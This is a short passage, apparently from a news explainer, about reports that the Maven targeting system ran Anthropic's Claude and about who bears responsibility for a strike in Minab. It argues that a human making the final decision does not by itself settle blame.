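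Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. Even if a human made the final decision in Minab, that would not show that the human was to blame. Investigators would still need to establish what that person saw, how long they had to look at it, and whether anyone had told them that the intelligence was old.
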